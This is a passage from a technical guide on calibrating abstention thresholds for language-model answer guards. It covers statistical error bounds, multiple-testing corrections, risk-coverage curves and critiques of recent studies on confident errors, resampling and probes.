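| Failure | Threshold on top probability | None option |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses track of the evidence | catches many | rarely picked |
| No option is right, and all are unrelated | misses many | catches nearly all |
| No option is right, but some are plausible | misses many | varies from 7% to 88% caught |
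| Several options are needed | usually misses | doesn't apply |
| Duplicate options split the probability | can withhold a right answer | doesn't apply |
| The input contains a false summary | misses most | rarely picked |
| The model misjudges a whole type of question | can miss most | not tested |

The two parts work best together because they catch different failures. The decision to abstain should take into account the probability the model gives the none option, as well as whether the model picks it. This is the easiest improvement for lists with plausible wrong options, and it needs no extra call. Where releasing a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a yes/no question about the winning option adds a check that the list can't provide.

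Catching a false summary requires checking the input itself. When Yang and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, write out its reasoning, it rejected 95% of the outdated summaries in logs of up to 8,000 tokens. Jev, asked the same question directly, rejected 70%.

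## Calibration: setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

A threshold of 0.50 or 0.90 means little until someone has checked it on cases with known answers. The steps, in order, are to collect labelled cases, split them, calibrate the probabilities, choose a threshold, and confirm it on cases not used for calibration or for choosing the threshold. Choosing the threshold needs the most care, because one that looks safe on a sample often does so partly by luck.

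### Collecting and splitting labelled cases

The team should draw the cases from the traffic the guard will handle, in the same proportions, and run them with the production prompt and option list. The sample has to include messages that fit no option, because any answer the guard releases for one of them is an error. Suppose a support desk labels 1,000 messages, 50 of which fit no department. The guard releases answers for 700 of the other 950, with 14 mistakes, and for 15 of the 50. In total, 29 of the 715 released answers are wrong, or 4.1%. Without the 50 messages that fit no department, the estimate would have been 2.0%.

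The opposite mistake is to remove the right department from the options for half of the tickets and then estimate the error rate on that set. These tickets are useful for testing the none option, but they make misfits far more common in the set than in practice.

Splitting the data into three parts is usually enough: one for fitting a temperature or training a new score, one for choosing the threshold, and one for confirming it. Messages from one customer or about one incident should stay in the same part. Otherwise the third part contains near-copies of cases used to build the guard, which makes it look better than it is.

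### Calibrating the probabilities

Temperature scaling applies one temperature, T, to every case. A caller who has only the probabilities can apply it by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. To fit T, the team tries a range of values and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss on the labelled cases, where "none of these" is the right option if no department fits. Jev's rounded zeros can make the log loss infinite, so the caller has to add a small constant to the probabilities first.

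As the theory section showed, applying a temperature can change how cases rank by top probability when there are more than two options. For example, a case with probabilities of (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) initially ranks above one with (0.50, 0.50, 0). Setting T = 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The square roots in the first case are 0.742, 0.474 and 0.474, so its top probability falls to 0.44. The second case stays at 0.50 because its two nonzero probabilities are equal, so it now ranks above the first.

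Therefore, no single threshold on the new scores will reproduce every selection that a threshold made on the old ones. The team has to set the temperature before it chooses the threshold, and choose the threshold again if the temperature changes.

Logistic calibration works on one score per case instead of the whole distribution. It turns a score z into an estimated chance of being right:

p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αz + β)))

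As long as α is positive, the ranking stays the same, so the guard can release the same sets of answers. This kind of calibration therefore makes no difference when the team picks the threshold by counting errors, but it matters when the threshold comes from costs, because the score then has to be an accurate probability.

### Thresholds from the cost of errors

Under RiskEval's scoring, a wrong answer loses L points, so Chow's rule sets the threshold at L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) included these thresholds in prompts for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.90 all four scored below zero on hard factual questions, so they would have done better by never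 answering. Asking each model twice and abstaining when the answers disagreed improved the scores.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also announced payoffs: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.70, so a model that followed this rule with accurate probabilities would be wrong on fewer than 30% of its answers. GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong.

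A guard outside the model applies the threshold exactly, but its decisions depend on the quality of the score. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) treated learning a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold to it as separate operations. Qwen3-14B answered short factual questions, then judged each answer true or false in a second pass. The raw score was the difference between the logits for "true" and "false". The researchers fitted a logistic calibration on 500 questions from TriviaQA. To improve the true-or-false judgement, they also trained a selector, a small add-on to the same model, on 8,000 labelled answers, and calibrated its score in the same way.

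The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer earned 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer lost points equal to the threshold, and an abstention earned 0. The table combines the results from both thresholds. The last column shows results on NQ-Open, a second set of questions, using the calibration from the first set unchanged.

| Filter | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk | Net score | Net score, NQ-Open |
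|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Calibrated score | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, calibration turned a losing filter into a winning one by making it much stricter, without improving the ranking. At 0.85, the calibrated filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers. The selector did improve the ranking. At 0.65, where the two filters had almost the same coverage, the selector cut selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. The extra labels alone can't explain this reduction, because fitting a logistic curve to the old score with the same 8,000 labels produced no gain.

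The researchers graded by exact match, and a partial human review found that 40 answers marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs that trained the answering model itself to abstain took 23.7 hours and gave no consistent gain, while three selector runs took 1.9 hours.

On NQ-Open, every filter did worse than never answering. If the selector's probabilities had been accurate, a threshold of 0.65 would have kept selective risk (the share of released answers that are wrong) below 35%, but it was 45.7%. The selector still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787. A team that moves a filter to new data should therefore suspect its calibration first.

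### Thresholds from a target error rate

Many teams would rather set a target error rate, such as at most 5% wrong among released answers. The obvious method is to sort the labelled cases by score and loosen the threshold while the error rate on the sample still meets the target. But if the sample error rate is right at the target, the true rate is about as likely to be above the target as below it. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes also favours thresholds whose sample error rate is low by chance.

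*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how often a threshold misses its target error rate on new questions. Five open models answered questions about medical images from three datasets, and the researchers set thresholds using between 100 and 2,500 labelled questions. With a target of 20%, the loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled sample missed it on the test questions in 409 of 778 cases. With a target of 10%, it did so in 350 of 514. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.80, which needs no labels, missed the 20% target in 12 of 28 cases.

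The alternative is to require that an upper confidence bound on the error rate meets the target. In the same experiments, with thresholds chosen this way, the error rate exceeded the 20% target in 1 of 210 cases, by 0.3 percentage points, and the 10% target in none of 34.

#### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The standard exact bound for an error rate is Clopper–Pearson. Suppose the guard releases m labelled answers, of which w are wrong. The upper bound is the largest true error rate R that would still give w or fewer errors with a probability of at least 5%:

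P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) = 0.05

With no errors, the left side is simply the chance of m right answers in a row, (1 − R)ᵐ. To bring the bound below 1%, m has to satisfy 0.99ᵐ < 0.05, or

m > log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

So the guard has to release 299 labelled answers without an error before a team can say, with 95% confidence, that the guard's error rate is below 1%. The next table gives the number needed for other targets and error counts.

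| Errors among released answers | Bound below 10% | Bound below 5% | Bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

Only released answers count. If the guard withholds half of all tickets, the team has to label about twice as many.

Strict targets are therefore hard to meet, and sometimes impossible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who used a related bound, could not certify a threshold at a 5% target in any of 462 attempts. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a useful share of answers can be certified. On one dataset, two scores had almost the same AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, but at a 20% target, 2.1% of answers could be certified using the first score and 7.1% using the second. Certification depends on how few errors there are among the most confident answers, while AUROC averages over all answers.

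Labels used to train a better score can't also be used to certify a threshold. With 500 labelled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could release 48.7% of its answers when Khanmohammadi and colleagues used every label to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when they used half to retrain the score. With 1,000 questions and one threshold for all five models, retraining raised certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. A team with a few hundred labels and a reasonable score should probably use the labels to set the threshold.

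The bound also assumes that the cases are independent. All five models answered each question, so their answers tended to be right or wrong together. For one score, treating the answers as independent appeared to certify 26.9% of them, but the threshold's error rate on the test questions exceeded the 20% target. Treating each question as one case certified 6.0% of the answers. A support desk has the same problem if 200 of its 299 tickets concern a single outage.

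#### Why a fixed safety allowance isn't enough

A simpler approach is to leave a margin below the target error rate. One published rule, LEC, acts as if the sample contained one more error than it did, then takes the loosest threshold that still meets the target. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which this rule fails. With 25 labelled cases and a target of 20%, they calculated a true error rate of 20.8%, averaged over all the samples the team might draw.

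The excess is small, but it rules out a general guarantee for the rule. The repair starts from a strict threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it by a limited number of cases. The repair is cautious. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, Qwen2.5-32B had an error rate of 16.0% when it released nearly all its answers. That was already below the 20% target, but the better version of the repair still withheld 22% of the answers. Learn then Test, an older approach that checks candidate thresholds with statistical tests, kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons.

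### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The 95% confidence of a Clopper–Pearson bound applies to one threshold fixed in advance. Suppose a team tries 20 thresholds, all with true error rates just above the target, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 64%. The sets of released answers overlap, which lowers that figure, but it can still be well above 5%.

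The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, and a 1% bound requires 597 error-free answers instead of 299. With 100 thresholds, it requires 757. The team has to fix the list of thresholds before looking at the labels.

A second remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and apply the bound on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that a single bound then needs no correction, however many thresholds were tried, because the second set had no influence on the choice.

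A third method is fixed-sequence testing. The team lists its thresholds from strict to loose, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, the first threshold must release enough cases to have a chance of passing.

### COIN and CIC

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is one of two recent methods that apply these bounds to language models. It computes the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the loosest threshold where that bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is at or below the target. If labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same source, then with 95% confidence the error rate among released answers is at or below the target.

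They argue that a correction is unnecessary because the error rate nearly always rises as the threshold loosens. Requiring every stricter threshold to pass does give protection, much like fixed-sequence testing. But the rule can't work as written, because a threshold that releases only one labelled answer has an upper bound on its error rate of at least 95%, even if that answer is right, so the search would fail at the first step. With a 20% target, the search needs to start at a threshold that releases at least 14 labelled answers, and the team should fix that threshold in advance.

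On CommonsenseQA, COIN used the entropy of the option probabilities as the score. For Qwen2.5-14B, the error rate over 100 random splits of the data averaged 14.2% with a 15% target and 16.1% with a 17% target. At the 15% target, COIN kept 85% of the right answers, compared with 49% for the earlier conformal alignment method. With only a tenth of the data used for calibration, the average error at that target fell to 13.1%, because a smaller calibration set widens the bounds and forces a stricter threshold.

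In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove a similar guarantee for their method, CIC, when each of a fixed list of K thresholds is tested at 5%/K. Their experiments don't follow the theorem. The published algorithm tests every score in the calibration data as a threshold at the full 5% and keeps the loosest that passes, even if a stricter one failed. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing, but the argument for skipping the correction for multiple tests requires stopping at the first failure, which their algorithm doesn't do.

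The table gives some of their CommonsenseQA results with the Clopper–Pearson bound, again over 100 splits. The score was the entropy of ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning.

| Model | Errors without a guard | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Average error, 10% target | Coverage, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 0 | 9.2% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0 | 9.0% | 61% |
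| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 34 | 9.0% | 62% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 86 | 7.1% | 13% |

When no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable, which is the right response to a weak model or a poor score. Whether a threshold passes also depends on the bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, which is easier to compute but looser, no threshold passed in any split for four of the seven models at the 5% target.

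The averages make the guarantee look stronger than it is. For Qwen2.5-14B, the error at the 10% target had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across splits. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, about one split in eight would have exceeded 10% error on its test half, though some of those would have done so because of chance variation in the test half itself.

For Vicuna-13B, the 14 splits that produced a threshold for the 5% target had an average error of 5.5%. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits how often calibration produces a bad threshold across all attempts, including those that produce none. When most attempts fail, the few that succeed tend to do so because of lucky samples, and a large share of their thresholds can be bad. A threshold found only after several failed attempts therefore deserves less trust.

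### A second threshold for the none option

A guard that also limits the probability of "none of these" has two thresholds. It releases the best department only if

p_best ≥ t and p_none < τ

For each pair (t, τ), the team counts the released answers and the errors among them, then computes the bound as before. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proves that this works for a related system with two thresholds, as long as the pair is fixed. In that system, the model first judges an answer from memory. If the model is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges again with a separate threshold.

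Each pair of values for t and τ counts as a separate test. In their main search, Badshah and colleagues try all pairs of observed scores without correcting for the number of tests, and they offer a corrected version as a conservative alternative. If both scores take 1,000 different values, there are a million pairs, and the correction raises the number of error-free answers needed from 299 to 1,673. With a fixed grid of ten values for t and five for τ, the number is 688. Choosing the pair on one set of cases and testing it once on another requires only 299.

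A guard can meet an overall error target and still perform poorly on misfits. In the support desk example, the guard released 15 of the 50 misfits, or 30%, yet the total error rate was only 4.1%. The team may want a second target, such as releasing at most 10% of misfits. To show that with 95% confidence, the team needs at least 29 misfits, and 29 is enough only if the guard releases none of them. If misfits make up 5% of traffic, the team would have to label about 580 messages to find 29. Tickets with the right department removed take less work to collect, but the team should report them separately from real misfits.

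### Lists of different lengths

A threshold derived from costs applies to any list length, provided that the probabilities are calibrated at that length. A single temperature may not calibrate them at every length. Suppose the top option's logit is 3 above those of its rivals, which are all tied. Its probability is 0.83 on a list of five and 0.51 on a list of 20. A temperature of 2 reduces these to 0.53 and 0.19, cuts of 37% and 63%. A temperature that suits short lists can therefore make the guard withhold nearly everything on long ones. Fitting a separate temperature for each range of lengths avoids this if there are enough labels.

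A threshold chosen by counting errors in a sample is valid only for that sample's mix of list lengths. For example, the error rate could be 2% on two-option lists and 12% on long lists, but 5% overall. If long lists then became more common, the overall rate would rise above the target.

When a company adds a department, the old labels may also be out of date. A new refunds team, for example, takes over some tickets labeled as billing in the sample, and perhaps some labeled as fitting no department. Somebody has to review the affected labels before recalibrating.

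### Confirming the threshold and watching for change

Finally, the team runs the finished guard once on the untouched cases. Since this tests only one threshold, or one pair, the bound needs no correction for multiple tests. If the guard releases 400 answers with 2 errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.6%. If the result misses the target, the team needs new cases to test an adjusted threshold, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.

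Even a confirmed threshold holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, and a change in the mix alone can raise the error rate. Suppose the share of misfits at the support desk doubles from 5% to 10%, and the guard treats each kind of message exactly as before. It then releases about 663 ordinary messages with 13 errors, plus 30 misfits, and the error rate rises from 4.1% to 6.2%.

A drop in coverage or a change in the average top probability can give an early warning without any labels. Measuring the error rate requires checking a random sample of released answers. If the team checks 100 a month and the true rate is 5%, it will find ten or more errors in only about 3% of months, so ten is a reasonable alarm level. This alarm is slow, however, because if the true rate doubles to 10%, each monthly check still has about a 45% chance of missing the change.

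### Groups with different error rates

An abstention rule that meets its target error rate overall can still have a much higher error rate for some groups than for others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues. In one dataset, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a treatment device. A model can learn to look for the device and then miss the fluid in patients who have not been treated.

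Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but results varied for the group with the lowest accuracy. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the guard withheld more answers, because the model's confident answers there were more often wrong. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

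To check whether abstention was uneven across groups, Jones and colleagues compared each guard with a hypothetical one that released the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The real guards did substantially worse for the worst group. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, raising the threshold improved all the groups. That training requires group labels, and someone calling a hosted model can't do it.

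A caller can measure coverage and selective risk for each group, such as messages in each language, and set separate thresholds where the results differ. Each group then needs its own labelled cases, with at least 59 released answers and no errors among them for a 5% bound. If a group's high-confidence answers are wrong more often than its low-confidence ones, raising the threshold increases the error rate among released answers, and the group's messages should go to a person until the model improves.

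## Tests of complete guards: gains, confident errors and scoring choices

A guard's coverage and error rate at one confirmed threshold aren't enough to compare it with another guard, because either can look safer just by withholding more answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower error rate, but the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% it was surest about.

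### The risk-coverage curve

A fairer comparison plots selective risk against coverage at every possible threshold. The ten tickets from the first section, with errors at top probabilities of 0.81, 0.47 and 0.34, give this curve, with risks rounded to the nearest 5%:

```
risk
30% |                                       *
25% |               *               *
20% |                   *               *
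15% |                       *   *
10% |
 5% |
 0% |   *   *   *
    +----------------------------------------
       10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80  90 100
                   coverage (%)
```

The threshold loosens from left to right. The curve jumps at 40% coverage, where the guard lets through the confident error at 0.81. The curve then falls as the guard lets through more correct answers.

The area under the curve is the average of the ten unrounded risks, 0.153. A score that ranked all three wrong answers last would get 0.065, and a random order would average 0.300. Subtracting the best possible area from the actual one gives the excess area, 0.088. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) instead divides the score's improvement on a random order by a perfect order's improvement. For the tickets, the ratio is 0.147/0.235, or 0.62.

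The area depends heavily on the few most confident answers. If the ticket at 0.97 had been wrong and the one at 0.81 right, the area would be 0.337, worse than a random order. Welch and colleagues also report a steadier version, which divides the released errors by the total number of cases instead of the number released. The same swap raises that area only from 0.11 to 0.14.

Any area measure also averages over settings that no team would use. If staff can read a fifth of all tickets, the error rate at 80% coverage is more useful, and the medical comparison of scoring methods in the previous audits used matched coverage for this reason. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having Qwen-7B verify its own answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% with the average log probability to 27.1%. At an error rate of 10%, coverage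 rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, verification had a lower error rate (39.5%) than the average log probability (44.4%) but a higher one than the total log probability (37.5%), so a comparison with the average alone would have missed the better baseline.

### Miscalibrated probabilities that still rank answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) ran an early large test of top probability on multiple-choice questions in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave 14 chat models about 21,000 questions from five datasets, phrasing each question two ways. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But the more accurate models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Falcon 7B got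 29% of questions right and had an AUROC of 0.518, while GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.855. Mixtral 8x7B was one exception, with 69% right and an AUROC of 0.616.

Plaut and colleagues then built a simple guard by choosing, for each model, the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions. With 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When the penalty was 1 point, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3 points, probably because abstaining then helps only when an answer is more likely to be wrong than right, and the model gave few such answers.

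Twenty labels were enough to find a useful threshold but too few to certify an error rate. Even if 20 released answers were all correct, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 14%.

### Wrong answers with near-zero entropy

Ranking well on average doesn't guarantee that a guard can reach a strict target. The Oxford study *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open questions, where the model writes its answer instead of picking from a list. It used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the options removed). The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B.

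The model answered each question once, and another model graded that answer. The first model then generated ten more answers at a higher temperature. Semantic entropy is the entropy of those ten answers after grouping them by meaning, as in the CIC experiments. It measures their spread, as the entropy of the choice distribution does when the model picks from a list, and is zero if all ten mean the same thing.

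With Qwen on TriviaQA, a large share of questions had almost zero entropy, and no entropy threshold can separate the right answers to those questions from the wrong ones. For Ministral on BioASQ, no entropy-based guard reduced the error rate to 15% while still releasing a useful share of answers. When the researchers set thresholds to meet strict error targets, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above those targets.

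Confident errors explain only part of that miss. For each target, Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that met it on 150 calibration questions. As the calibration section explained, a threshold chosen this way often misses its target by chance alone.

#### Adding a correctness probe

To address this, they trained a correctness probe on 700 graded questions per model and dataset. The probe is a logistic regression that uses the model's activations just before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. For Qwen, the probe gave different values to answers that all had zero entropy, and it often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. They then used a second small regression to combine the probe with an entropy-based score.

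Phillips and colleagues report that the combination generally did better than entropy alone, but their full results show that this depends on the starting score. The table shows the number of model-dataset pairs, out of 12, in which the probe improved each measure. The target gap is the average distance between the target error rate and the error rate on the test questions, over targets from 5% to 30%.

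| Score combined with the probe | AUROC improved | Excess area improved | Target gap improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of the answer | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Semantic entropy, predicted from activations | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The probe clearly helped the two scores that need little compute. It made semantic entropy from real samples worse about as often as better, and the effect varied by model. Excess area improved on all three datasets for Qwen and Gemma but got worse on all three for Llama. Each test set had only 150 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

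The losses probably arose because the researchers trained the combining regression on the same questions as the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than it is on new ones, so the regression may have given it too much weight. For Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.772 and the probe alone 0.569, yet the combination reached only 0.628. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the bias from reusing the questions but consider it mild. A team can avoid it by fitting the combination on questions the probe hasn't seen.

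To measure the target gap, the study used the model's unguarded error rate whenever a guard released nothing at any target in the range. A guard therefore gets a bad result even when it correctly withholds everything because the target is out of reach. The gap also treats error rates above and below the target alike, so with a target of 5%, an error rate of 2% counts as much as one of 8%.

Extra signals may help mainly among confident answers. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) added a new internal signal to top probability and entropy, but any change in the risk-coverage curve at 70%, 80% or 90% coverage was within noise. When the guard instead kept the half of answers with the highest top probability, then used the new signal to withhold half of those, the error rate among the remaining answers roughly halved on two datasets.

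#### Model size and confident errors

Larger models' errors aren't necessarily easier to catch. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, tested nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters on short questions. They counted the wrong answers given when the model had put at least 20% of its first-token probability on tokens that begin the right answer. These made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 47% in the largest Llama.

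In about 80% of these cases, the model started with a fitting token and then continued incorrectly, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Sharing a first name is weak evidence that large models know the answers they get wrong. The remaining cases are more relevant to a guard, because the first token was already wrong. The average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, while in the base versions it stayed near 0.30 at every size. A guard with a threshold of 0.50 would accept an error at 0.57.

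### Guards that ask again

If an interface returns only text, a guard can repeat the question and withhold answers that change. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask each question twice, inserting "I don't know" at a random place among the options the second time. Their guard releases the original answer only if the model picks it again. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets, using 100 questions for each pairing of model and dataset.

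Composite risk is the share of all questions on which a guard either releases a wrong answer or withholds a right one. The guard reduced it to 29.4%, from 40.3% without a guard. A threshold on the entropy of the model's output reduced it to 36.6%, and asking the model to verify its answer reduced it to 32.6%. The last figure implies that verification withheld no right answers, which seems unlikely.

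Second Guess and the entropy guard were compared at different levels of coverage. Based on the published rates, Second Guess withheld 29.4% of answers, and 68% of those were wrong. The entropy guard's threshold was fixed at one standard deviation above the mean, so it withheld only 12.8% of answers, and 64% of those were wrong. The two were about equally good at choosing what to withhold, so a stricter entropy threshold might have closed much of the gap.

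The models seldom picked "I don't know". Of Qwen's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, 2 changed to that option and 21 changed to another answer, so the guard mostly detects answers that change when the list of options changes slightly. Reordering the options might work as well, but the study didn't test this. The benefit also shrank as accuracy rose. The fitted line reaches zero at about 83% accuracy, so a router that already gets 90% of tickets right may gain nothing.

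#### Five answers instead of two

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question and used the entropy of those answers as the score. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts made up of school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and small formatting tasks.

| Agreement among five samples | Cases | Wrong |
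|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 421 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61.6% |

Even one dissenting sample was a strong sign that the majority answer might be wrong. Loosening the threshold to allow answers on four-to-one splits raised coverage from 81.0% to 94.2% but lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 84.2%, which implies that the majority answer in those splits was right only about 46% of the time.

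But all five samples agreed in 40 of the 101 errors. This score has no stricter setting than full agreement, so its error rate can't go below 9.5% on these prompts. It also ranked answers only moderately well on the multiple-choice questions (AUROC 0.656) and the arithmetic (0.680). The AUROC was 0.963 on the formatting tasks, where the samples only had to agree on whether they met a rule.

A different model may not repeat the same mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added disagreement between models to disagreement among one model's samples, and selective risk fell at nearly every level of coverage. On HotpotQA and XSum, a news summarisation dataset, accuracy at 90% coverage rose by more than 1.5 percentage points. The improvement is modest given the extra computation needed to run more models, but the method targets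 errors that resampling one model can't reveal.

### Written reasoning can hide doubt

Reasoning models pose another problem for guards that use the choice distribution. In the experiments on stated confidence, answer probability lost much of its advantage when models reasoned before answering, and two studies help explain why.

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer MMLU questions twice, once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen option rose in every model, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Reasoning also changes which answers a model gives, so they repeated the analysis on questions where both prompts led to the same answer. On those questions, the calibration error still rose with reasoning in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1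 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

A higher calibration error could be harmless if right answers still ranked above wrong ones. Welch and colleagues tested this ranking on open models that answer questions about images. Scores based on the probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers well when the models did not reason and substantially worse when they did, even where reasoning improved accuracy. The ranking worsened more for a model trained to reason than for one only prompted to reason.

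They give the explanation suggested earlier, that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it. In one example, a model misreads a 2-inch length in a picture as 3 inches. Its probability for "3" climbs as the reasoning converges on that number, and ends higher than without any reasoning. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the effect, because it tended to come with lower confidence.

Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable and often improved, since each answer comes from a new chain of reasoning that can lead to a different conclusion. A guard for a reasoning model should therefore compare the answers from complete runs instead of using the probability of the final answer letter, although each run repeats all the computation needed for the reasoning.

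On the harder datasets, the area that measures released errors as a share of all cases improved with reasoning because the models made fewer errors, but the ratio to a perfect order got worse. The area is the right measure for deciding whether to turn reasoning on, while the ratio is more informative for choosing a score once reasoning is on.

### Entropy and internal probes on confident errors

Since probes read activations instead of output, they might catch errors that entropy misses. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, Fraunhofer IAIS, November 2026) compared probes with entropy on 4,000 PopQA questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model gave one main answer and five samples, and could say "I don't know". Among questions where none of the six answers was right, the researchers called an error uncertain if at most two samples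 repeated the wrong main answer, and confident if at least four did. Llama and Gemma made more confident errors than uncertain ones.

The probe flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. But it didn't separate the two groups better than the entropy of the first answer token in any of the models. It did beat entropy at predicting whether any of the six answers would be right.

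They also pushed each model's activations towards "unknown" and recorded how much more often it abstained.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 points | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Confident errors were about as hard to change with the push as right answers were. Applying the push only to questions flagged by a probe or by entropy protected some right answers, but neither flagging method was better overall. Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance that flagging keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many right answers as applying the push to every question. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, entropy met it only in Llama, and neither met it in Gemma.

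This is consistent with the Oxford result because the two probes were trained on different tasks. The Oxford probe learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what a guard needs to do. The Fraunhofer probe learned to spot questions for which no right answer turned up, and the model had abstained, rather than answered wrongly, in 68% to 92% of those training examples. A probe for confident errors probably has to be trained on them, so a team would first have to collect enough examples.

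### External guards and abstention training

Another approach is to train the model itself to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared this with external guards in October 2026, at matched coverage. For a fixed number of released answers, the errors that remain are

errors after = errors before − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

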